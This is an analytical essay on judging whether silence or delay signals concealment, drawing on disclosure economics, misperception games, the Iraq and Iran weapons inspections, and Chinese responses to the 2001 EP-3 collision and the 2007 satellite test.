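The prior should come from comparable cases rather than memorable ones. Jervis remarked in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that Hitler's career did not change the probability that any other state was an aggressor, though it made later leaders quicker to see one. An actor's own past is better evidence, but it can go out of date. For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most European statesmen believed that Bismarck had aggressive plans, although his main aim was to preserve the status quo. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like those he had earlier used to prepare for war.

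### What silence says about hidden information

An observer whose request goes unanswered at least knows that an answer is due. With other silences, the observer often can't be as sure that there is anything to report. A company that publishes no result from a dangerous-capability test may be hiding a bad result, or it may never have run the test.

Economic theory at first suggested that such silence should hardly exist. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may keep quiet or be vague, but can't lie. A seller with 100 apples will put that on the label. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 does better to label it too, and the same reasoning continues down to the empty box. Even "at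 least six apples" comes to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If a seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty.

Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman with several facts to report or conceal. The buyers adopt what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to tell them everything. Participants in the disclosure experiments described earlier were much less sceptical, at least at first.

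The argument requires that claims cost nothing to make, that buyers can verify them, and that buyers know the seller has the information. Milgrom acknowledged that his proof in effect lets the buyer check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." He suggested dropping that assumption by making the number of facts random, but left that work to others.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers managers who withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. In the model, a manager sometimes has no forecast and can't prove it, so managers with bad forecasts can keep quiet and pass for managers with none. Investors mark the firm down for its silence, but not to the worst case, so the unravelling that would push every manager with a forecast to disclose it stops partway.

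Let q be the chance that a company has a test result, and F the share of results bad enough for it to hide. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, restates the model in a form that gives the chance of hiding, once the company has been silent, as:

> qF ÷ (qF + 1 − q)

Suppose 60 per cent of companies ran the test (q = 0.6) and 30 per cent of those are hiding the result (F = 0.3). Out of 100 companies, 40 have no result and 18 are hiding one, so 31 per cent of the 58 silent companies are hiding a result. An observer who assumes that 95 per cent of companies ran the test (q = 0.95) would put that figure at 85 per cent.

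Those figures keep the cut-off for hiding fixed. In Dye's model the sender chooses the cut-off, hiding whatever would look worse than silence. If observers think the sender probably knows, silence looks worse and the sender discloses more. In Grossman's apple example, suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, but the seller may not have counted the apples. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the seller counted, the seller hides any count below about 39, and has hidden a count for 37 per cent of unlabelled boxes. At 95 per cent, the seller hides only counts below about 18, yet has hidden a count for 78 per cent of unlabelled boxes. (In this example the share is 1 − √(1 − q), where q is the chance that the seller counted.) A higher q therefore still makes silence more likely to be concealment, but by less than if the cut-off stayed fixed.

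Jervis's *perception of centralization* affects the estimate through q. An observer who pictures a company as a single mind will assume that it ran the obvious test and that whoever writes the safety report has seen the result. In a real company, the test may have slipped to next month, or one team may have the result and not know that another needs it.

Another innocent reason for senders to leave things out is their audience's limited attention. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can absorb only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer can then conclude that the omitted facts are no better than the weakest one reported, but not that they are terrible.

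Fully rational observers should sometimes count lateness slightly in an organisation's favour. *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) extends Dye's model to two periods and two pieces of news. In the model, investors who have heard one piece grow more pessimistic about the other the longer they hear nothing about it. But when a manager discloses only one piece in all, the share price ends up higher if the disclosure came late, because a manager who said nothing in the first period probably knew little then, which makes it less likely that there is a second, hidden piece of news. The proof depends on managers learning things at random times, so it does not cover a company with a fixed publication date.

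Later events can sometimes help observers tell the two explanations apart. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considers a case in which investors learn bad news from another source and managers then release figures showing that things are not quite that bad. The managers may well have had those figures all along and withheld them while silence made the company look better than the figures would have.

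A run of silences is more informative than a single one. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines changes that AI developers made to their published safety frameworks without announcing them. It argues that people writing a changelog record the changes they intended and miss those they weren't paying attention to. Inattention can explain why some changes go unannounced, but not why those changes would mostly go in one direction. Suppose a company weakened its commitments about as often as it strengthened them, and 10 of its 12 unannounced changes were weakenings. Inattention alone would produce 10 or more weakenings about 2 per cent of the time. Even then, the pattern might not be planned, since staff may announce the improvements they are proud of and not bother with the rest.

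Penalties for withholding information can make silence more common. Dye's 2015 paper adds damages that a seller must pay to buyers if somebody discovers that the seller withheld information. Over a wide range of assumptions, higher damages lead the seller to disclose less. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset the seller has said nothing about, which makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to the state should not have this effect, because the buyers would get none of it.

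### When a suspicion justifies acting

An estimate of 45 per cent doesn't tell anybody what to do. That also depends on the cost of a false alarm, meaning that the observer treats an ordinary delay as a hostile one, and the cost of a missed threat. If p is the chance of strategy, acting on the suspicion is worthwhile when p times the cost of a missed threat exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the observer should act when:

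> p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed threat)

If missing a threat is four times as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold is 20 per cent. In the example with a 20-day mean and no stuck files, the observer crosses it on about day 16. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the observer reaches it on day 44. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold is 80 per cent and the observer should wait until about day 72.

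This reasoning underlies Jervis's concession that leaders who overestimate hostility might be unwise to correct for it. The concession applies to how leaders act and doesn't justify inflating the estimate. An official who prepares for stalling after estimating its probability at 20 per cent still thinks the delay is probably innocent, and should say so when briefing others. Otherwise a colleague may treat the precaution as evidence of stalling and add a second safety margin.

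The amount of suspicion needed to justify a response also depends on the response. Looking for the same information elsewhere makes sense early because it does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, whereas a mistaken public accusation can do a lot of harm.

### How false alarms feed on themselves

The harm from a false alarm depends partly on how the other side reacts, possibly out of fear, so the observer can't look it up in advance, even though the threshold formula requires it. Observers often overlook this because, according to Jervis's twelfth hypothesis, people who aren't hiding their intentions tend to assume that others see those intentions correctly.

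In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) work out the consequences in a series of games. They define *mistrust* as uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, *misperception* as an imperfect view of what it has done, and *misunderstanding* as uncertainty about what the adversary has seen or how far it trusts you.

In the simplest game, two governments each choose a friendly or a hostile action. If both are friendly, each gets 1, and if both are hostile, each gets 0. A friendly government that meets a hostile one loses l, while the hostile one gets g, which is less than 1. A normal government therefore wants to do whatever the other does. A "bad" government is always hostile. Friendship is worth the risk only if the chance that the other side is bad is no more than:

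> (1 − g) ÷ (1 − g + l)

This is the same threshold as before, since 1 − g is what a normal government loses through a false alarm and l is what it loses through misplaced trust. If g is 0.5 and l is 1, the threshold is one third. But now *both* governments have to be below it. Suppose everybody knows that A is harmless, but A distrusts B. B expects A to be hostile out of fear, so B is hostile too, even if B is just as harmless.

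When the governments move in turn, the second sometimes mistakes a friendly act for a hostile one. The arithmetic is the same as for a late reply. If 10 per cent of governments are bad, and harmless ones look hostile 13.5 per cent of the time, a single hostile-looking act raises the estimated chance that the first government is bad to 45 per cent, as 40 days of silence did. That is above the one-third threshold, so the second government responds with hostility.

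The outcome depends on whether the first government knows that the other side misread it. If it knows this, it can interpret the hostile reply as a response to an error and keep making friendly moves until the other side sees one correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that, in this case, two normal governments always end up at peace.

If it doesn't know, the error can last for ever. Suppose misreadings happen 5 per cent of the time. A makes a friendly move, but B misreads it, becomes 69 per cent sure that A is bad, and is hostile in the next round. A sees this hostility. B may have misread A earlier, or A may be misreading B now, but both are unlikely, so A becomes 53 per cent sure that B is bad and turns hostile as well. From then on neither can learn anything, because a frightened government and a bad one behave identically.

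Colombia in 1948 partly fits this pattern. After the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán was murdered, mobs took over the streets of Bogotá. The Conservatives interpreted the unrest as a Liberal move against them, and their reaction escalated the conflict into a long civil war. It ended in 1957 with a power-sharing agreement that hardliners helped negotiate, so neither side had to become more moderate first.

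Such spirals need not disappear as information improves. The political scientist Andrew Kydd found that they should make up only a small share of conflicts in a one-off game, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky get a different answer when the game repeats and each side remembers only the other's latest move. The two sides then fall into conflict after a misreading and start afresh at regular intervals, once enough time has passed that some old misunderstanding could easily explain the hostility. With the payoffs above and a 10 per cent prior, they start afresh every 12 rounds if misreadings happen 1 per cent of the time, and every 118 rounds if misreadings are ten times rarer. In both cases they spend about 6 per cent of rounds in conflict. A rare misreading does more harm when it happens because nobody thinks of it as an explanation, which was also the problem for the observer who expected replies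 within five days.

These results come from games and depend on the games' assumptions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that little is known about how often real governments misread friendly acts. Their players care only about the current round, so nobody makes a conciliatory move for the sake of later rounds. In the spiral games, a hostile act is never mistaken for a friendly one, so the games leave out successful concealment, which a suspicious observer worries about most.

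Their deterrence game partly makes up for this. In it, one side gains from a hostile act unless the other punishes it. If the defender forgave every ambiguous act, the attacker would always attack. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would treat every alarm as an error and stop punishing. So the attacker attacks occasionally and the defender punishes occasionally. With the defender's payoffs used above, the attacker attacks 2.4 per cent of the time if 5 per cent of cases are misread, and 6.3 per cent of the time if 13.5 per cent are. For delays, this suggests that slow and erratic offices give stallers better cover, and so may attract more of them. It also means that an observer known to excuse every late reply can expect more late replies.

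In 1968, Jervis made a related complaint about spiral theorists, who argued that fear of the West explained apparent Soviet aggression. He thought they had mostly assumed this and offered little evidence. In his view, they disagreed with the advocates of deterrence because the two camps saw Soviet intentions differently, not because they had different theories of international politics. The spiral argument can be a reason to treat a false alarm as more harmful, but it isn't evidence that a particular actor is harmless. In the earlier example, a missed threat was four times as harmful as a false alarm, and the observer acted on day 16. If a false alarm sets off a quarrel that makes it as harmful as a missed threat, the observer should wait until day 44.

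The contrast between known and unknown misreadings also suggests a step that risks less than either accusing or waiting. The observer can tell a ministry, for example, that a request sent on 3 March has had no reply and that the silence is starting to look like a refusal. If the delay is ordinary, the ministry now knows how its silence looks and can look for the file. A ministry that is stalling can still say nothing, but ordinary delay is a less likely explanation for silence after a reminder than before it.

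## Missing records in Iraq and delayed inspections in Iran

Arms inspectors ask governments for documents and access on known dates and record the replies, so their reports are good evidence about suspicious delays. In early 2003, Iraq could not show what had become of weapons it said it had destroyed, and Iran would not let inspectors take samples at a workshop in Tehran. Many observers concluded that both governments were hiding something. They were right about Iran, but Iraq, which had hidden a great deal in the early 1990s, had no stockpiles by 2003.

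### Weapons destroyed in secret

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to destroy its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq could not freely export oil until it complied. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear programme.

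According to UNSCOM figures reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and kept back 85, and it declared none of its biological weapons. Much of the evidence for what happened next comes from the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that interviewed captured officials and read captured files after the 2003 invasion. Its 2004 findings are usually called the Duelfer report, after the group's head, Charles Duelfer, and the section *Regime Strategic Intent* covers the leadership's decisions. The inspections were more thorough than the Iraqis had expected, so in July 1991 Saddam Hussein ordered his son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. Crews blew up missiles and warheads and buried them in the desert.

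Iraq told UNSCOM about the destruction only in March 1992. In 1997 it wrote to the Security Council that the destruction had been "entirely unrecorded" because nobody had foreseen a need to prove it.

Some of Iraq's claims were false. Iraq said that 15 special missile warheads reached a site called Nibai on 8 July 1991 and that crews destroyed them there the next day, and it produced a document to support this. An aerial photograph from 9 July showed no warheads and no destruction. Iraq also dated the destruction of some missile launchers at Bismayah to July 1991, and coached its witnesses to agree. Photographs contradicted this too, but Iraq did not change the date to October until August 1997. Officials had also planted and moved wreckage at some of the sites. Other parts of Iraq's account proved correct.

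According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, UNSCOM could not account for about 16,000 unfilled munitions and 550 filled with mustard gas, mainly because Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret.

The inspectors had good reason to distrust gaps in Iraq's records. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. Five weeks later Kamil fled to Jordan. Iraq feared what he might reveal, so it withdrew its declaration and invited UNSCOM's chairman, who was about to leave Baghdad, to see boxes of weapons documents at Kamil's chicken farm. Security forces had been hiding these papers since 1991. After Kamil left, a crew spent nearly two days burning about a quarter of them, then trucked the rest to the farm overnight. The papers were genuine, but UNSCOM concluded that the highest levels of the regime had been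 deceiving it, and it began to search for more documents. From then on, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether a missing paper had been burned by the crew or was still being hidden by Iraq.

### Disorder, fear and ambiguity

The Survey Group concluded that Iraq's capability was essentially destroyed in 1991 and that Saddam wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended, although he had no written plan. The Congressional Research Service (2004) summarised the findings for American legislators, saying that the pre-war assessments of Iraq's capabilities were mostly wrong but those of Saddam's intentions were probably right.

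Some of Iraq's paperwork went missing through ordinary disorder. In 1997 the minister of military industrialisation, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, made his staff hand over any weapons documents they still had, which filled whole rooms. He passed them to the office that dealt with the inspectors but later could not say what that office had done with them.

The biggest gap, however, arose because Saddam's men destroyed the weapons in secret to keep inspectors from learning what Iraq had made, which a careful record would have revealed. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, told interviewers that Saddam wanted people to keep their knowledge in their heads because inspectors might find it on paper. The lack of records was therefore at least partly deliberate, but the years of failed verification that followed were a by-product, and they did Iraq enormous harm by prolonging the sanctions. Amir al-Sa'adi,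 one of Saddam's advisers, thought the decision to destroy the weapons secretly had been about as damaging as the decision to invade Kuwait.

In 1996 and 1997 the Iraqi regime had weapons staff sign statements about any documents they held, on pain of death. This brought in a lot of paper, but it could also have given anyone who later found an old file a strong reason to burn it. Fear and secrecy also kept people inside the regime ignorant. According to RFE/RL's report of Duelfer's testimony to the US Senate, many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether their country had these weapons. A foreign agent who recruited one of them could have accurately reported what the officer believed and still been wrong about the weapons.

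Outsiders who thought one man controlled Iraq were exaggerating only slightly. The Survey Group wrote that Saddam "was the Regime in a strategic sense". But a ruler who makes every important decision may still be unable to produce a list of shells. Observers can be right about who controls a government and still overestimate what it knows about itself.

Iraq may also have been deliberately ambiguous, though this is disputed. Saddam had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988 and believed that chemical weapons had stopped its offensives. The Survey Group thought that he wanted to keep Iran uncertain about what he had left, and that he feared inspections would expose his weakness. If so, part of Iraq's reticence was strategic, but it was aimed at Iran, and American analysts who thought it was aimed at the United States misread it.

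This explanation is well known, but the evidence for it is weaker than many assume. The statement that Saddam hid the truth to avoid looking weak comes from his cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid, whom the Survey Group used as its example of an evasive prisoner. Even al-Majid said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* reports that scholars have found no strategy of "deterrence by doubt" in millions of pages of Iraqi records, and that the general who coined the phrase later retracted it. Saddam repeatedly told his subordinates that Iraq had no banned weapons programmes, so the officers who were unsure had either not heard him or not believed him. The archives are strong evidence against a bluff, but weaker evidence against the possibility that Iraq was simply reluctant to let foreigners, and through them Iran,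 see how little it had.

### How analysts read the gaps

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. A review led by Richard Kerr, a former deputy head of the CIA, found that pre-war analysis had relied heavily on information from before the inspectors left.

In November 2002 the Security Council demanded a new weapons declaration from Iraq. On 7 December Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages and said, truthfully, that it had no banned weapons. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Council in January that most of the declaration reprinted earlier documents and that it seemed to contain no new evidence on the open questions. American officials took this as more concealment. But if Iraq had destroyed its weapons without keeping records, it would also have had little new to send. A thin declaration was about as likely in either case, so it should hardly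 have changed anyone's estimate of whether Iraq had banned weapons.

The mistake resembles the one that Dye's model of disclosure highlights, which is overestimating the chance that a silent party has the information. The Iraq Inquiry records that UNSCOM had found the lack of documents on the biological programme "difficult to accept". That was reasonable, because the regime taped its high-level meetings almost obsessively.

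Observers also had a good argument based on Iraq's lost revenue. While the oil embargo was in force, the Washington Institute pointed out that Iraq had given up more than $100 billion by failing to comply, and it seemed unlikely that anyone would give up so much to protect nothing. Economists call an action a *costly signal* if it conveys intentions credibly because an actor with other intentions would find it too expensive. But Saddam had underestimated the losses. He at first expected sanctions to last no more than three years, and after the chicken farm the Iraqis learned to associate cooperation with closer scrutiny and longer sanctions. A government can lose a great deal of money through a series of bad guesses, without ever deciding that what it is protecting is worth the loss.

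In 2005 the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, reviewed the intelligence failure. It found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and wrote that they "were simply wrong". According to Porter, the commission found that analysts believed in an Iraqi chemical weapons programme because they were predisposed to. It did not blame them for suspecting Iraq, but thought they should have come closer to the truth and been franker about how little they knew.

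The Siasat Daily's *CIA document reveals US analytic errors before Iraq war* quotes the CIA's 2006 review, which found that analysts had spent too little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed and that its statements by the end of 1995 were mostly accurate. The change was easy to miss because Iraq's outward behaviour had changed only a little. Mark Lowenthal, a former CIA official, told AFCEA that he and his colleagues had thought about Iraq "as a bunch of weapons systems" and had lost sight of the country. Analysts who think this way will not consider how fear might affect what a scientist does with old files.

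In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) judged the analysts less harshly than the commission did. He argued that, given Saddam's record, hidden weapons were the most plausible explanation of what the analysts saw, and that better analysis would mainly have made them less certain. This conclusion is less comforting than the commission's because it means that analysts can do their job properly and still favor the wrong explanation.

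### The workshop in Tehran

In 2003 the IAEA was trying to find out how Iran had learned to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran was building plants at Natanz that would enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. In February Iran admitted that the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran had made centrifuge parts. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* describes the company's site as a small complex that had been identified as a watch factory. Iran did not have to declare a workshop that only made parts, but it should have told the IAEA if it had tested centrifuges there with uranium.

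Inspectors can check for this by wiping surfaces and sending the cloths to laboratories that look for microscopic particles of uranium. The dispute over sampling at Kalaye went as follows:

| 2003 | Events at Kalaye Electric |
| --- | --- |
| Late February | The IAEA asks to visit and take samples. Iran refuses, because it has not yet accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider rights. |
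| March | Inspectors see part of the site. Iran keeps one building closed, saying that it is used for storage and that no keys are available. |
| May | Inspectors see the whole workshop but take no samples. |
| June | Iran turns away inspectors who have come to take samples. |
| 10–13 July | Iran refuses again and says that it needs time to propose a comprehensive solution. |
| 9–12 August | Inspectors take samples. They notice considerable changes to the premises since their earlier visits. |
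| 16 September | The IAEA tells Iran that the samples contained enriched uranium of kinds missing from its declared stock. |
| 21 October | Iran admits in a letter that it tested centrifuges there with uranium. |

Most of these dates come from three reports by the IAEA's director general, all titled *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* and issued in June, August and November 2003. CBS News reported the June visit when Iran turned the inspectors away.

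Iran gave reasons for both its refusal to allow sampling and the building work at the site. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said on state television that the site was not nuclear and that agreeing would bring a rash of similar requests, according to Electricity Forum's *Iran reiterates no sampling at alleged nuke plant*. Officials said they were turning a storage facility into a laboratory.

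According to the IAEA's November report, Iran later said that staff had tested centrifuges with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002 and had reached 1.2 per cent uranium-235, compared with about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. It said the tests had used 1.9 kilograms of gas that it had earlier reported lost through leaking valves. In early October, officials also told inspectors that the Kalaye centrifuges had been scrapped. At the end of the month, they showed inspectors the centrifuges, which they had stored elsewhere in Tehran.

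This was strategic delay, and Iran more or less said so. Dawn's *Iran has complaints over IAEA report* (2003) records that President Mohammad Khatami explained the concealment as a response to American efforts to stop the programme and impose sanctions. The concealment did not prove that Iran was building a bomb. The director general wrote that he had so far seen no evidence linking the hidden work to a weapons programme, though he also said that it would take time to rule one out. Iran said that the particles of highly enriched uranium, the most alarming laboratory result, had arrived on imported centrifuge parts, and by 2005 the IAEA's evidence mostly supported this fairly innocent explanation.

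### Signs of deliberate stalling

The length of the delay did little to show whether it was deliberate. Iran took about 24 weeks to allow sampling at Kalaye, and 14 weeks to answer written questions that the IAEA sent in the same month as its sampling request. Those questions were also partly about centrifuges, so the 14 weeks is a poor measure of Iran's normal speed, but nobody could have inferred a plan from the difference between the two response times.

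Iran was slow about some things and quick about others, which was more telling. In the spring it let inspectors take samples at Natanz but not at Kalaye, though a slow bureaucracy should have delayed both. Iran's lawyers could answer that Natanz was a declared nuclear plant and Kalaye was not, and the IAEA agreed that Iran had no duty to declare a parts workshop. But in May Iran set that objection aside and let inspectors walk through the whole Kalaye building. After that, the worry about setting a precedent was a much weaker reason to refuse samples, and Iran was mainly protecting whatever might be on the walls and floor.

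The building work was stronger evidence, because somebody who stalls usually needs the time for something. Ordinary delay would not explain renovating the one workshop that inspectors wanted to sample. The timing could still have been a coincidence, but a laser laboratory at Lashkar Ab'ad showed a similar pattern. The IAEA asked about the site in May 2003 and got in on 12 August, when officials said they had moved some of the equipment out. In October Iran admitted that it had carried out laser enrichment experiments there and had dismantled the equipment in May.

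Iraq had done much the same in 1991. UNSCOM often gave 24 hours' notice of an inspection, and Iraqi officials used the time to remove material, which they returned after the inspection. By the winter of 2002–03, this sign of concealment had largely disappeared. Blix told the Security Council on 14 February 2003 that his teams had inspected more than 300 sites without notice and had almost always got in promptly.

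Inspectors could also test some of the excuses. Iran claimed to have developed its centrifuges from published information and computer simulations, without using uranium. The IAEA's centrifuge experts visited in June and judged that nobody could have reached the level they saw at Natanz that way. Nobody could disprove the excuse about missing keys on the day, but it could explain only a short delay, because an organisation that has mislaid its keys can find them or change the lock within a week.

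The inspectors did not reject all of Iran's explanations. When they found particles of depleted uranium at a research reactor in Tehran, Iran suggested that some had come from imported shielded containers. The IAEA compared the particles with samples from the countries concerned and concluded in August that this was possible.

Iraq's excuses show why this test needs caution, since the photographs of Nibai and Bismayah exposed lies about weapons that Iraq did not have in 2003. A disproved excuse is good evidence that somebody is deceiving the inspectors, but much weaker evidence about what they still have. Analysts needed to estimate separately whether Iraq was hiding something and whether it was hiding a current arsenal. The distinction mattered in Iran too, where the renovation at Kalaye covered up tests that had ended in 2002, but the programme had moved to Natanz and was still growing.

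### Whether this is hindsight

The right signs are easy to pick out once the answer is known. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay by Davis, a CIA analyst who taught a course on intelligence failures. Davis warned that critics overestimate how well they would have done and underestimate the ambiguity analysts faced. He wanted to blame analysts only if they had not used their usual methods and those methods would have led to a sound judgment. He proposed to "blame history" if no available method would have worked.

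The case against Iran did not depend on hindsight, because people wrote the signs down before the outcome was known. The director general's report of 26 August 2003 described the changes at Kalaye, the experts' doubts, and access that was "slow in coming and incremental". Even earlier, an American official had called the simulation story "extremely implausible", according to the Arms Control Association. The laboratory results arrived in September and the admission came in October.

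That answers only part of the objection. If the samples had come back clean, hardly anybody would remember the building work, and American officials had sounded just as sure about Iraq a few months earlier. A proper test would count how often renovation or a failed excuse turned out to be innocent across all the sites where inspectors had to wait. The 2003 reports contain far too few negative findings for such a count, though there are some. In October, for example, inspectors saw no sign of enrichment at an industrial complex at Kolahdouz that press reports had linked to it.

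The evidence that might have corrected the error about Iraq was weaker. Kamil had told UN inspectors in 1995 that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons, and *Newsweek* reported this shortly before the invasion. But his defection had also exposed years of Iraqi lies, so people could cite him as evidence either that Iraq had disarmed or that it was still hiding weapons.

The inspections of 2002–03 were better evidence, and a rough calculation shows how much they could have changed an analyst's mind. Suppose the analyst began 90 per cent sure that Iraq had hidden stockpiles, and that if it did, each site visited had a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing them. If the stockpiles existed, the chance of finding nothing at 300 sites would be 22 per cent. Finding nothing would therefore reduce the analyst's confidence to 67 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance per site, it would fall to 31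 per cent. The calculation treats the visits as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence, because Iraq could have kept its weapons somewhere the inspectors would never think to look.

On either assumption, the analyst should have become much less sure that Iraq had the weapons, but could not have known that they were gone. Jervis reached a similar conclusion. A government that fears a missed threat far more than a false alarm might still want to act at 31 per cent, but it could also have waited for more inspections. Finding nothing at another 300 sites would have lowered even the more suspicious estimate from 67 per cent to 31. The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began the next day.

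## China's silences after the 2001, 2007 and 2023 incidents

The inspectors in Iraq and Iran had months to check excuses against evidence, but officials in a military crisis may have only hours to decide why the other side isn't answering. American officials faced this problem with China in 2001, 2007 and 2023. As far as outsiders can tell, the first two silences came mostly from secrecy, confusion and slow coordination, while the third was an open refusal.

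### The unanswered calls of April 2001

At 9:07 a.m. on Sunday 1 April 2001, a Chinese F-8 fighter and an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided about 70 miles off Hainan island. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at a naval air base on Hainan, where Chinese troops detained its crew of 24. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried to call the foreign ministry in Beijing, but nobody would speak to him.

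The Americans involved remember the length of the wait differently. In ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), State Department official Darryl Johnson says an assistant foreign minister received Prueher at 7 p.m. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), Prueher remembers an urgent call from the ministry at about nine. By these accounts, he waited ten to twelve hours. China made its first public statement about 13 hours after the collision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001).

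President George W. Bush had been in office for ten weeks, and his staff wondered whether China was testing him. Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's China analysis, recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026) that he told them one pilot had caused the collision: Wang, who had flown recklessly close to American planes before. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, asked Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, the same question. Blair also said no, because he saw none of the other intelligence signs that should accompany a planned move against Taiwan or in the South China Sea.

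The specialists therefore avoided reading too much into the silence, but they had trouble keeping the White House convinced. On 2 April Bush publicly complained about "the lack of a timely Chinese response". Around the fifth day, White House staff were still calling Wilder to ask whether he was sure. The U.S. Institute of Peace's *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* (2008) observes that Americans value direct communication in a crisis, while China attaches more importance to symbolic gestures. That may be one reason unanswered calls alarmed Washington so much.

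Some of the causes were ordinary. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that China's bureaucracy essentially closes on Sundays (*Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours*, 2001). Johnson heard later that most of the leadership, including President Jiang Zemin, had been out of town planting trees. Tang Jiaxuan, the foreign minister, was in Nice.

China's reply would have been slow even if everyone had been at their desks. Swaine's *China's Assertive Behavior Part Four* says that at the start of a crisis, the party leader usually calls an enlarged meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making group. The meeting has to agree on what happened and on the principles for handling it. Party, military and government intelligence reach it separately, and no office reconciles them beforehand. Blair learned at a later seminar in Beijing that Hainan had sent up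 five reports of the collision, all different. Chinese participants told him that the leaders simply hadn't worked out what to do.

Much of this evidence comes from Chinese officials and scholars, who might prefer their government to look slow rather than hostile. Swaine also calls many of his observations tentative. But the evidence that offices were closed and the foreign minister was absent doesn't depend on what those officials and scholars said.

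Civilian leaders also depended on the military for the facts. The official Chinese version was that the American plane had suddenly veered into the fighter. Mulvenon, in *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis*, traces this version to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), where it probably passed through several levels of command before any civilian saw it. He found no report of civilian officials going to the base to investigate. Nobody could accuse the army of lying without strong evidence, which they could get only by questioning its story. American officials publicly blamed the Chinese pilot almost at once, which Mulvenon thinks made it even harder for civilians to doubt the PLA.

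Prueher, a former naval pilot, explained to a room of Chinese officials why the slow EP-3 could not have rammed a fighter 300 metres away. Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, saw that the men he took for soldiers stared ahead, while those in suits looked shocked. He believed the diplomats were only then learning that the PLA's account was false. He was guessing from their faces, and Mulvenon says it may be impossible to know whether the PLA lied to the leadership.

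Later delays in the same crisis had other causes, so no single explanation accounts for all of them. The foreign ministry promised that American diplomats could see the crew on the second day, but officers on Hainan kept them waiting until late on 3 April. Ted Gong, an American official sent there, remembers his Chinese counterparts saying that they had no telephone line to Beijing. The government also applied pressure deliberately by holding the crew for 11 days and demanding an apology. Wilder thought the leaders also wanted time to mourn the pilot publicly before they settled.

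Ordinary explanations can be wrong too. Jiang's trip to Latin America explains the slow progress of the talks less well than Johnson thought. Johnson recalls that the talks virtually stopped when Jiang left on 4 April and moved again once he returned, around 9 April. But the Congressional Research Service records that Jiang was not due back until 17 April, and that the two sides were exchanging drafts of a letter by 6 April and agreed on it on 11 April. Wilder inferred from the trip that Jiang did not expect a serious crisis, because a president who did would have stayed at home.

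### Twelve days after the satellite test

On 11 January 2007 the Chinese military destroyed one of the country's old weather satellites with a missile, scattering about 950 large pieces of debris and thousands of smaller ones. China had not warned anyone. The dates below come mainly from Mulvenon's *Rogue Warriors?* (2007).

| 2007 | Official statements about the test |
| --- | --- |
| Soon after 11 January | The US government asks Beijing about the test and gets no substantive reply. |
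| 18 January | The White House makes the test public. Australia's foreign minister says Chinese diplomats have told his government that they aren't aware of it. |
| 19 January | A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman says he doesn't know. A defence ministry official dismisses the reports as hearsay. |
| 20–21 January | The foreign ministry confirms the test privately to Christopher Hill, an American assistant secretary of state. |
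| 23 January | The foreign ministry confirms the test in public and says it threatened nobody. |

The famous twelve-day wait was thus for a public statement. Washington had a private answer two or three days earlier. At about the time of Hill's meetings, Foreign Minister Li Zhaoxing was still saying he had no confirmed information.

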